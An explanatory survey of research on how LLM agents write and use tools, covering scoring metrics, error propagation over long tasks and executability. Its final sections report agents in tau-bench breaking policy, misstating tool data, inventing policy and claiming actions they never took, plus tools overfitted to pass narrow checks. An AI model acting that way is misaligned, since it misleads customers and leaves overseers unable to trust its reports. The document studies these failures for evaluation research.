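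The judge may also be more lenient than the tests. In a rubric that Xia and colleagues use to filter recorded runs, an assistant whose tool has failed can still earn full marks by offering a workable alternative, such as clear manual steps. If the final judge followed a similar rubric, some of the task success score reflects the solver's resourcefulness rather than the tool's quality. The score is also relative to the reference tools, so even with a correct formula it would not simply be the share of tasks completed.

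The hard test score can thus underestimate how useful a tool is for ordinary requests, while measuring task success can miss bugs that affect only unusual ones. A company publishing a model-written tool for thousands of users would need the tests, because someone will eventually enter a negative price.

### Counting what survives each level

The averages above are ungated. Xia and colleagues also report gated, unconditional rates for four sizes of Qwen3, under the name cumulative pass-through:

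| Qwen3 model | Single pass: level 1 → level 4 | Survivors | Agent: level 1 → level 4 | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.11% → 0.12% | 11% | 65.34% → 8.85% | 14% |
| 14B | 17.52% → 3.99% | 23% | 84.06% → 7.97% | 9% |
| 32B | 24.84% → 5.44% | 22% | 83.02% → 15.69% | 19% |
| 235B | 31.60% → 9.47% | 30% | 91.36% → 30.01% | 33% |

The "Survivors" columns show the percentage at level 4 divided by the percentage at level 1. Running its code tripled the largest model's pass rate at level 4, from 9.47% to 30.01%. Almost all of this gain came from passing level 1 more often. Of the work that passed level 1, about 30% also passed level 4 in the single-pass setting, compared with 33% in the agent setting. For the 14B and 32B models, this share was lower in the agent setting.

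These figures support the researchers' conclusion that repair mainly removes early structural failures and leaves the deeper ones as the bottleneck. Their claim that repair also improves retention at the late levels is true only of the percentages of the total. The fall for the smaller models need not mean that repair made their tools worse, because the servers that start without any repair are probably the simplest, and simple servers are also more likely to pass the later levels.

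Another measure, the signal–validation alignment score (SVA), is meant to show how well an early score such as Schema-F1 indicates later success on tasks. For each item i, let s_i be the early score and r_i the later success:

```
SVA = (sum of s_i × r_i over items with s_i > 0)
      / (sum of s_i over the same items + number of items with s_i = 0)
```

Suppose four servers have early scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and later success of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The numerator is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 1.1. The denominator is 2 + 1, or 3, so the SVA is 0.37.

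For the 235B model, the SVA of Schema-F1 was 0.19 in a single pass. Xia and colleagues report that alignment reached 0.58 in the agent setting, and they take this to mean that the early signals became more informative. But SVA doesn't behave like a correlation. If every server has an early score of 1, that score can't distinguish useful servers from useless ones, yet SVA still equals the average success, which could be 0.2 for a weak model and 0.6 for a strong one. Average success rose and zero scores became rarer when the model could run its code, so SVA would have risen even if Schema-F1 had become no better at predicting success. An ordinary correlation among the servers that started would be better evidence.

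### Text that disagrees with the results table

Some of the paper's prose describes numbers that do not appear in its main results table:

| Result | In the prose | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, hard tests, single pass → agent | 0.129 → 0.726 | 0.037 → 0.255 |
| Qwen3-32B, execution, single pass | 0.938 | 0.282 |
| Qwen3-32B, Schema-F1, single pass | 0.880 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-235B, task success, single pass → agent | 0.193 → 0.622 | 0.287 → 0.472 |

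According to its caption, the table has updated metrics, so the prose probably refers to earlier results. This section uses the table's scores wherever the two overlap.

This changes one of the stated conclusions. In the table, the 235B model beats Qwen3-32B on task success in a single pass, by 0.287 to 0.178, but is slightly behind it in the agent setting, by 0.472 to 0.495. The prose gives the opposite order in both settings. The results still support the general claim that rankings can change with the setting, but the explanation that larger models make better use of execution feedback does not fit these two models.

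The pass-through figures may also come from the earlier results. As an agent, Qwen3-14B passes level 1 in 84.06% of cases, but the table gives its compliance as 0.686 and its execution as 0.807. A pass rate that required both could not exceed 68.6%.

A training experiment has the same problem. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 successful examples of tool writing, and its task success rose from 0.336 to 0.399 as an agent, but only from 0.012 to 0.026 in a single pass. The untrained model's test scores in the agent setting are 0.307 on the soft measure and 0.456 on the hard one, but the main table gives 0.243 and 0.121. If hard means stricter marking, the hard score should not be above the soft one. Training plausibly helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

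### When somebody else writes the specification

Tool-Genesis makes the model infer the interface, but many companies already have a formal description of their services. *Making REST APIs Agent-Ready* (2025) evaluates AutoMCP, a system that generates MCP servers from specifications written in OpenAPI, a common machine-readable format for describing web services. In a sample of 1,023 calls to tools generated from 50 real services, 76.5% succeeded initially. The failures came from mistakes and omissions in the specifications. After corrections that averaged 19 lines per service, 99.9% of the calls succeeded.

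This is a much easier problem, because the service already does the work and the generated server only has to pass calls to it. Still, it suggests that writing correct schemas depends largely on having correct information.

A harder version gives the model the schema but not the code. *MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 projects built from public templates for automated workflows, with 911 tools in total. The model sees each tool's schema and place in the workflow, then writes the tool's Python code in one attempt. The evaluator first substitutes each written tool on its own and runs that tool's tests. It then substitutes all the written tools in a project at once and runs the project's integration tests.

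In a separate exercise, the model gets the tool schemas and the first half of a workflow, and must write the remaining steps and the program that runs them.

| Model | Individual tools passing | Projects passing with all written tools | Completed workflows that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 41.0% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.3% | 45.0% | 10% |
| o3 | 56.7% | 39.0% | 46% |
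| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.5% | 34.0% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.1% | 33.0% | 6% |

GPT-5.1 was also tested, and 58.3% of its tools passed. On Tool-Genesis, its hard test score in a single pass was 0.161. The tests differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a gap this large fits the idea that inferring the interface is a big part of the difficulty.

The drop from 63.8% to 41.0% doesn't establish that tools which work alone often fail together, although Yang and colleagues interpret it that way. The first figure is a percentage of tools and the second a percentage of projects. The average project has about nine tools, and if each had an independent 63.8% chance of working, all nine would work in fewer than 2% of projects, so 41% is surprisingly high. Faulty tools probably cluster in the harder projects, or the integration tests miss some faults that the individual tests catch. To show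 that tools which work alone fail together, the evaluator would have to take only the projects in which every tool passes its own tests and count how many still fail.

The workflow results are clearer evidence that models have trouble connecting tools. Of 743 failed runs with usable error records, 31.9% failed because the workflow called a tool with arguments that its schema did not allow, and another 24.8% had syntax or import errors. The classification is automatic and approximate. Skill at writing tools also did not reliably predict skill at connecting them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest share of projects passing with its own tools but produced a working workflow in only 10% of cases.

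### Tools that stay in the library

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) studies agents that keep the tools they write and can reuse them in later tasks. Each session has 11 tasks in a fixed order. Some need a capability that no existing tool provides, such as decoding an unfamiliar data format, and later tasks need the same capability on different data.

The researchers saved 222 tools that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written under three procedures and ran each one on 10 to 22 new inputs that tested the capability it was supposed to provide. Of these tools, 215 got every input wrong. The agents still completed between 31% and 34% of the tasks that a program could check. In one session with a Claude Sonnet model, task completion was 0.95, although the main tool the agent had written failed all 12 of its new inputs.

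Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute this to overfitting. The agent writes a tool to suit the example in its task, and the task checks only that example, so nobody notices that the tool fails on others. To confirm that the tests could be passed, they wrote reference tools by hand for all 16 capabilities, and these passed every test.

Two details complicate this explanation. First, in the main experiment, an agent that wrote no tools completed 33.7% of the tasks, compared with 35.8% for an agent that wrote them freely. Most of the completed tasks may therefore not have depended on the written tools, in which case broken tools could hardly have lowered the score. Second, it is odd that so many tools scored exactly zero on ten or more inputs, since a partly correct tool should get a few right. The tests may have required a form of input or output that the agents had no way to know, as with the field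 names in Tool-Genesis. Testing the handwritten tools would not reveal such a mismatch, because the people who wrote them knew what the tests required.

Even so, before an agent stores a tool for later use, somebody should test it on inputs that the agent did not see while writing it.

### Judging an interface by whether another model can use it

Schema-F1 measures how closely an interface resembles one that already exists. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SMITH, a method that needs no reference interface and trains a single model both to write tools and to use them. The model is given four solved examples of a puzzle, such as converting numbers between bases, and writes a Python function with a JSON schema. An evaluator model, an earlier copy of the one in training, then answers 16 harder questions of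 the same kind. It receives the schema but not the code, so an unclear description of an argument leads to wrong answers.

Training is by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward for each attempt steers the model. The reward for writing a tool has separate parts for different kinds of failure:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 0.5 if there is one function and one schema with matching names and parameters, otherwise 0 |
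| Use | The share of the 16 questions answered correctly through a successful tool call |
| Quality | An LLM judge's rating from 0 to 1, halved if the schema and function disagree, or −0.5 for a syntax error |

A well-formed tool that leads to 12 correct answers earns 0.5 + 0.75, or 1.25. The training method treats the quality rating as a separate reward. Answers that the evaluator model works out without the tool earn nothing, so a useless tool gets no credit for the model's own ability. The task success score in Tool-Genesis carries the risk of giving that credit.

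On ten kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained this way answered 79.9% of questions correctly. The same model without the training got 58.3% with a simple tool-writing procedure and 76.5% with the best of the more elaborate ones. The trained model's tools also helped other models. LFM2.5, which has 350 million parameters, went from 11.6% without tools to 42.9% with them, about the same as with tools written by a 30-billion-parameter model without this training (41.5%).

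Tam and colleagues credit the gain to training both skills together, but their comparisons support the separate quality reward better. The full method scored 78.3% on the unfamiliar puzzles. Without the judge's rating it scored 67.8%, slightly less than a model trained only to write tools (68.8%). A pair of separately trained models, one for writing tools and one for using them, scored 58.9%, but the writer in that pair came from a training run that scored only 59.4% on its own. The researchers did not pair the better writer with the separately trained user, so the effect of joint training remains uncertain.

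The training also helped a little with tools that other people had written. On BFCL version 4, excluding the web-search items, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 45.1% to 48.6%, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained with the same method improved from 43.3% to 55.8%.

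## Why can a model that makes good single calls fail a long task?

Small models that get more than 85% of BFCL's single-turn items right succeed on only about half of its multi-turn conversations. Part of the drop occurs because a longer task has more places to go wrong. The rest depends on how a mistake affects later calls.

### The product rule

Suppose a task needs eight calls and a model gets each one right with probability 0.95. If the calls are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. For N steps with the same probability p:

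```
chance that all N steps are correct = p^N
```

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the rule to find the number of steps H at which the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

| Accuracy per step | Chance that 8 steps are all correct | Steps at which success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 7 |
| 95% | 66% | 14 |
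| 99% | 92% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

A benchmark of single calls would barely separate a model with 99% accuracy from one with 99.9%, but by this rule the second could handle tasks ten times as long.

The product rule assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that the task needs every step, that a mistake at one step does not affect the others, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Repair makes a large difference. If an application catches half of the bad calls and a retry always fixes them, accuracy per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance of eight correct steps rises from 66% to 82%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, work through a longer case with invented numbers. An agent makes a mistake in 3% of its steps, so the product rule gives it a 5% chance of finishing 100 steps without one. If each step after a mistake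 brings a 25% chance of repairing it and a 5% chance of irreversible failure, the agent finishes with no unrepaired mistakes about 60% of the time.

### Mistakes that cluster

Unless errors at different steps are independent, a model with 95% accuracy per step could complete anywhere from 60% to 95% of eight-step runs without a mistake. The figure is 95% if all the mistakes fall in the same 5% of runs. It drops to 60% if no run contains more than one mistake, because the mistakes then spread over 8 × 5%, or 40%, of the runs.

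There is some evidence that mistakes cluster in real tool use. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee counted a tool as on the usual path if more than half of the successful runs used it. After a call off this path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. An agent that took a sensible alternative route would produce the same pattern, though, so these calls were not necessarily mistakes.

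The rule also fails when step accuracy is averaged over easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right in half of its tasks and 80% in the other half. Its average is 89.5%, from which the rule predicts 33% success over ten steps. But the model would complete 90% of the easy tasks and 11% of the hard ones, or 51% overall.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, so that doubling the task's length squares the success rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later view that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that success rates at different task lengths can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same success rates. Repeated runs of each task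 help, since they show whether the failures concentrate on particular tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the product rule as a useful baseline rather than an established law.

### The same call with two histories

To measure how much a model's own mistakes harm its later calls, an evaluator can score each step twice. In teacher-forced scoring, the evaluator puts the correct earlier calls and results in the model's input before every step, even if the model got them wrong. In free-running scoring, the model continues from its own calls. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how to select tools for an agent, uses teacher forcing as its main setting because it is useful for testing one component in isolation.

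*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) scored five open models both ways on artificial tasks that needed one to eight calls in sequence. Each tool takes a whole number and returns another. The model must choose the next tool based on whether the current number is even or odd, and pass it that number. A call is correct if both the tool and the number match the reference.

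The results for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model tested on chains of eight, were:

| Calls in the chain | Accuracy with correct history | Accuracy with own history | Propagation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

Propagation loss is the share of a model's accuracy that disappears when it has to work from its own history:

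```
propagation loss = 1 − (accuracy with own history / accuracy with correct history)
```

For six calls, the loss is 1 − 0.179/0.572, or about 0.69. Accuracy in the correct-history column also falls, from 0.700 to 0.543, which suggests that a longer history makes the task somewhat harder even without mistakes. The loss excludes this effect because both accuracies come from chains of the same length.

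Each accuracy is an average over all the calls in a chain, including the first, which no earlier mistake can affect, so accuracy at the end of the chain is lower than the average. Llama-3.1-8B made 320 wrong calls in its 65 six-call chains. Of these, 63 (19.7%) were in the last position, so only two chains ended with a correct call. The product rule gives nearly the same number, since 0.572⁶ is 3.5%, or about two chains in 65.

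But Llama-3.1-8B was not very good at single calls, with an accuracy of only 70%. The stronger models made few or no mistakes, so these tasks were too easy to show how far mistakes spread in a strong model. Qwen3.6-27B got all 298 of its free-running calls right, and gpt-oss-120B made one original mistake. Llama-3.3-70B made seven mistakes in chains of four calls, but six of them were on the last call, so they could not affect later calls. In chains of six, its propagation loss was 0.19, but this was measured on only 12 chains.

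### Why no later call could match

Each tool computes (a × x + b) mod M, the remainder after dividing a × x + b by M. The schema does not include the constants a and b, which are different for each tool. In an invented chain with M = 1,000, the model starts with 412 and must call the first tool listed when the number is even and the second when it is odd.

| Step | Tools listed | Reference call | Model's call |
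|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `kep`, `lum` | `kep(412)` returns 241 | `lum(412)` returns 886 |
| 2 | `ruf`, `dov` | `dov(241)` returns 657 | `ruf(886)` returns 978 |

The first call is a mistake, because 412 is even. The second follows the rule, since 886 is even and `ruf` comes first in the list. An exact comparison still marks it wrong, because the reference call is `dov(241)`. The model never received 241 and can't calculate it without the constants in `kep`, so every later call will fail too, unless the model makes a lucky guess.

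Noorain and colleagues recorded 869 calls that came after a mistake, and none matched the reference. They had wanted to estimate two properties of each model: how often it recovers, and how severely a mistake harms the next calls. They define severity as:

```
severity = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake / accuracy before any mistake)
```

Because the scores contain no correct calls after a mistake, severity is 1 for any model that makes a mistake. Recovery can't be measured either, because a model that tried to correct a fifth of its mistakes would get the same scores as one that never tried. A statistical model fitted to the scores still gave severities of 0.92 and 0.73, and the standard checks on the fit showed no problem. The product rule matched the Llama results so well because it assumes that mistakes are never repaired, and the scoring made repair impossible.

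Noorain and colleagues extend this conclusion to benchmarks that match calls or their results against a fixed reference, which seems too broad. An agent that looks up the wrong customer can often search again, find the right one and then make the calls in the reference. The result holds where the reference contains values that the agent can no longer obtain, and the researchers say that tests on BFCL or τ-bench tasks would show how general it is.

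### Scoring from the value the model holds

The alternative is to judge each call by the state the model is actually in. In the invented chain, `ruf(886)` would then count as correct because it is the right next call from 886. Noorain and colleagues applied this rule to outputs they had already saved, so they needed no new model calls.

| Model | Severity, exact match | Severity, scored from the model's own state | 89% interval |
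|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.149 | 0.021 to 0.268 |
| ALLaM-2-7B | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.066 to 0.503 |

Llama-3.1-8B was about 15% less likely, in relative terms, to continue correctly after a mistake than before one. Most of its apparent collapse under exact match therefore came from the unreachable reference, and a smaller part from worse decisions. The estimate for ALLaM-2-7B is harder to interpret because the model tended to choose the opposite tool from the one the rule required, so it was hardly doing the task. The arguments were unusually easy, since the model only had to copy a number from the previous turn, and all 389 mistakes made on a correct path were wrong tool choices.

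Under this scoring, correct calls no longer imply a correct outcome. If an agent looks up the wrong booking, then cancels it, refunds it and confirms the cancellation, three of its four calls are right given the booking it holds, but it has cancelled the wrong trip. The evaluator also needs a way to work out the right call from any state the model might reach, and models' scores are harder to compare because they no longer face the same questions. Noorain and colleagues report both scores, with exact match as the main one.

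Sinha and colleagues scored models in a similar way in an experiment without tools. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. They then planted wrong totals in the history. The more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning may therefore keep a model's decisions from getting worse after a mistake, but it can't supply a value that the agent never obtained.

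### Valid calls with missing or outdated values

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, used FuncBenchGen, a program that generates new tasks for every test, to study how models keep track of values. The model gets some known values, a target to calculate and a set of functions with random names. Each function's description gives its input and output types. The model has to work out from these types how the functions connect, because it isn't shown the graph. A function that receives a wrong value returns a random wrong number with no error message.

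A user might ask an agent to find a sightseeing tour near their hotel and book a taxi for an hour after it ends. The agent can't search for tours without the hotel's location, or book the taxi without knowing when the chosen tour ends.

| Model | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
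| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The seven models tested all date from 2025, so their scores are less informative now than the types of failure. By the product rule, doubling a task's length should square its success rate. For GPT-5, squaring the rate at five calls predicts 53% at ten, well above the actual 38.2%. Squaring that 38.2% predicts 14.6% at 20 calls, which almost exactly matches the actual rate.

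Difficulty also depends on more than the number of calls. With ten required calls, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time when nine of the functions fed directly into the last one, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain of dependent calls had between four and eight links. Irrelevant functions that accepted the same types of value as the useful ones also lowered scores considerably.

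A schema check would have caught hardly any of the errors. GPT-5 made 6,054 faulty calls, and none of them named a missing function or had the wrong number of arguments. In 79.6% of them, the model supplied a value it had not yet obtained, which is like booking the taxi before choosing the tour. In the other 20.4%, it used an incorrect value that an earlier call had returned. In one run, GPT-5 called the right function on its fifth attempt, then ignored the result and passed on a number from an irrelevant function.

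As a remedy, Maekawa and colleagues made every function return a list of all the values found so far, including the wrong ones. The list added no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required calls and distracting functions rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Much of GPT-5's difficulty was evidently in keeping track of the values, since it could use them when they were listed. The list helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 very little.

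### Predicting a long task from its steps

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the product rule, which predicts a chain's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps. In the study, 19 models repaired and completed failed requests to simulated web services, first as separate subtasks and then in chains of up to 20. For chains of 20, excluding two that no model completed, the separate results predicted 41.4% success, but the models achieved 74.4%. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate subtasks, which predicts about 35% success on chains of 20, but it completed 72.7% of them, even with the two excluded chains counted.

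Some of this gap comes from the grading. The evaluator checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, and half of the successful runs on the nine remaining chains made 14 calls or fewer for 20 nominal subtasks. Of the 219 failed runs on these chains, 169 made all the right changes and got only the final answer wrong, and 167 of those 169 came from two chains.

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, seem to find the opposite. They fine-tuned four small models on customer-support conversations and tested them on individual turns, giving the model a correct history each time. The average share of turns that an LLM judge accepted rose from 28.5% before fine-tuning to 47.7% after. But when the best model, Qwen3-14B, had to work from its own history, it completed only 8 of 77 conversations that needed tools, and the judge considered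 none of the 77 fully successful.

About 70% of the turns were text replies, so the average over turns hid most of the problem. Even with a correct history, Qwen3-14B matched the reference exactly in only 18.1% of its tool calls. With about 2.2 tool calls per conversation, the product rule would predict roughly two completed conversations out of 77. The agent completed eight, probably in part because it could retry an invalid call up to twice.

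A version of the product rule holds even when the calls aren't independent. The chance of a run with no mistakes is the chance that the first call is right, times the chance that each later call is right given that all the calls before it were. An evaluator can estimate these factors from teacher-forced scores if the scores are kept separate for each step and the correct history resembles one the model would have produced itself.

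Accurate steps do not guarantee a completed task, though. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which labels the steps of 1,000 runs, reports correct and incorrect steps in both successful and failed runs, and the model with the lowest task success had relatively high step accuracy. A low per-call score is good evidence that a model will fail tasks in which every call matters, but a high score measured with a correct history does not show whether it will complete a long task, because the model never had to keep its own records or continue after its own mistake.

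## Can an agent complete a task although its calls fail or break the rules?

An agent can also complete a task when one of its calls fails or breaks a rule. It might omit `booking_id`, then correct the call after reading the error. Or it might cancel the Friday booking without asking for the confirmation that the company's policy requires. In both cases, the final database is still correct.

### The first rejected call

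*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent gets before one of its calls can't be carried out. A call is executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit the schema, the values it refers to exist, and the environment is in a state that allows the action. This is stricter than schema validity, since a request to cancel a nonexistent booking can fit the schema. It is weaker than functional correctness, since the Saturday cancellation is executable but not functionally correct. A fixed program replays each run and applies these tests, without a reference sequence or an LLM judge.

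The program's verdicts give three measures for runs of varying length:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| First-error depth | The position of the first rejected call, or one more than the number of calls if there is none |
| Trajectory executability rate | The share of runs in which every call is executable |
| Recovery rate | Among runs with at least one rejected call, the share that still complete the task |

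In one example, a user wants to delete a contact, and the agent passes the contact's phone number to a tool that expects an internal identifier. The schema allows this because both are strings, but no contact has that identifier, so nothing changes. The agent then searches by phone number to get the identifier and deletes the contact. The first-error depth is 1, and the run counts as not executable even though the last two calls worked. An agent that searched first would need only two calls and get full credit.

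### Splitting the success rate in two

Let q be the trajectory executability rate, s the success rate among runs without a rejected call, and r the recovery rate. Out of N runs, qN have no rejected call, and a share s of them succeed. The other (1 − q)N have at least one, and a share r of them succeed. Adding the two groups of successes and dividing by N gives:

```
success rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r
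```

The identity always holds, whatever the benchmark, because every run belongs to exactly one of the two groups.

Rezaeian and colleagues tested three models on 564 tasks: 200 multi-turn conversations from BFCL, 200 scenarios from ToolSandbox, and all 164 airline and retail tasks in τ³-bench. Each model attempted every task once in each of four agent designs, for a total of 6,768 runs. The simplest design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In the second, the model writes a plan first but is not required to follow it. The third gives the agent the plan as an explicit instruction. The fourth also does this, but first a model checks the plan for missing tools, bad arguments and unmet conditions, and sends it back for revision if necessary.

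The most extreme result came from Llama 4 Maverick on BFCL, working from an unchecked plan. Only 10 of its 200 runs had no rejected call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded. The recovery rate is therefore 138/190, or 0.726, and the identity gives:

```
0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74
```

The agent completed 74% of its tasks although its executability rate was only 5%. In 93% of its successful runs (138 of 148), at least one call was rejected. Of all its runs, 47% went wrong on the first call.

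### The same success with half the executability

With GPT-5.4, two designs had the same success rate on BFCL but very different executability.

| Design (GPT-5.4) | BFCL: executability | BFCL: recovery | BFCL: success | τ³-bench: executability | τ³-bench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Optional plan | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Unchecked plan as instruction | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
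| Checked plan as instruction | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

The checked plan had no meaningful advantage in success on BFCL, but the agent using it had a call rejected in 12 of 200 runs, compared with 106 for the agent with the unchecked plan. On ToolSandbox, the unchecked plan had slightly higher success (0.69 to 0.63), but its executability was again about half that of the checked plan.

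The recovery rates on BFCL are odd, though. Across the three models, agents with an unchecked plan recovered in 348 of the 426 runs that had a rejected call, while the other three designs together recovered in 2 of 473. A plan is unlikely to make an agent that much better at repairing mistakes, so the kinds of calls rejected probably differed between the designs. For example, the replay program rejects a call if the agent has not yet obtained the information needed for it, but a real tool might accept the call if the value happened to be right. If many of the 426 runs had rejections like that, "recovery" would be a misleading term.

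Checking the plan in advance did not bring the same benefit on τ³-bench. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve, because nearly all its runs were executable under every design. Llama 4 Maverick had plenty of room, but its executability was lower with the checked plan (0.51) than with the unchecked one (0.60). Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan goes out of date as the customer replies and the records change, though they did not test this. In a separate comparison that started from identical plans, letting GPT-5.4 check up to five versions of each plan changed executability by 0.006 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.030). The checking added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task.

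The τ³-bench scores also show nearly the reverse of the Llama case. GPT-5.4's ReAct agent had no calls rejected in 95% of its runs but completed only 43% of the tasks. Most of its failures must have come from calls that the tools accepted, from calls it never made, or from what it told the customer.

### The right database and the wrong conduct

Executability covers only whether the tools accept a call, and a booking system will normally accept a cancellation even if the agent forgot to ask for confirmation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied lapses like this in *Beyond Task Completion: Revealing Corrupt Success in LLM Agents through Procedure-Aware Evaluation*. The paper is unrelated to Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's study of stored tools, which has the same main title. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench,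 which scores the final database and the agent's replies.

An LLM judge then read every transcript alongside the policy and made four consistency checks:

| Check | What the judge compares | How the booking agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Tool results with what the agent tells the customer | The tool returns a refund of 40 euros and the agent promises 80 |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy with what the agent says about it | The agent invents a 48-hour period for free cancellation |
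| Policy compliance | The policy with what the agent does | The agent cancels without asking for confirmation |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did with its actual calls | The agent reports a cancellation it never requested |

Two more checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every question. A successful run still counts as a success only if it passes all six checks. Cao and colleagues call successful runs that fail any of the checks "corrupt successes".

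| Model and tasks | Success, original → gated | pass^4, original → gated | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.24 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.18 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.31 → 0.04 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 → 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.06 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 → 0.16 | 0.46 → 0.03 | 76% |
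| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the attempts counted as successes broke a rule, misinformed the customer or failed another check. When these attempts were no longer counted as successes, pass^4, the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed, fell to between 2% and 24%. Mistral scored higher than Kimi on retail tasks before this change but lower afterwards.

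In one airline case, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but passed the customer to a human representative with a summary that began "Gold member". The task required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged, so the run got full marks. The representative could well have paid compensation that the customer was not entitled to. In another case, Kimi booked the right replacement flights but told the customer that one of them left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 23:00.

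Since these runs passed the benchmark's own checks, most of the violations probably lie in what the agent said, offered or skipped, rather than in wrong records. Some are much more serious than others. In one, Kimi said that basic economy tickets can't be changed but didn't mention that the customer could still upgrade the cabin. Either that omission or a departure time that is wrong by six hours is enough to fail a run. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Until violations are weighted, the gated scores are better read as the share of runs with no detected fault than as the share that a company could tolerate.

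### GPT-5 as judge and candidate

The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested and performed best. A model grading its own output might miss faults because it would produce the same reasoning or misread the policy in the same way.

To check the judge's findings of unnecessary or forbidden actions, Cao and colleagues compared the agent's calls with those the task expected. This confirmed 60 of 67 findings of unnecessary actions and 155 of 171 findings of forbidden ones. They also read 150 randomly chosen verdicts on other types of error and agreed with 134, and they reviewed all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand.

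| Model | Flagged airline successes | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 36 | 34 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 63 | 60 |

The review confirmed 124 of the 131 cases (95%), at almost the same rate for each model. The judge therefore flagged few cases wrongly, and its false alarms were not noticeably more frequent for the two rival models. Removing the seven false alarms would lower the share of corrupt airline successes from 27% to about 25% for GPT-5, from 38% to 35% for Kimi and from 78% to 74% for Mistral.

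The review can't rule out that GPT-5 was lenient when judging its own transcripts, because the researchers read only the successes it had flagged. Any fault it missed would have stayed in the unflagged group. Finding such faults would require reading a sample of the unflagged runs or repeating the exercise with a judge from another company. GPT-5 also had the highest success rate before any judging, so its first place is plausible, but the size of its lead is less certain. The most common errors were policy violations for GPT-5 (35% of its errors), false statements about policy for Kimi (48%) and false data for Mistral (28%). Some execution errors were not the agents' fault, because the simulated customer had ended the conversation before the agent could act.

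High violation rates among successful runs depend heavily on which rules are counted. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got a perfect score on τ²-bench. But the most common violation in the paper's wider set of Claude runs was sending text and a tool call in the same message, which the instructions forbid but few customers would notice.

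### Skipping the lookup

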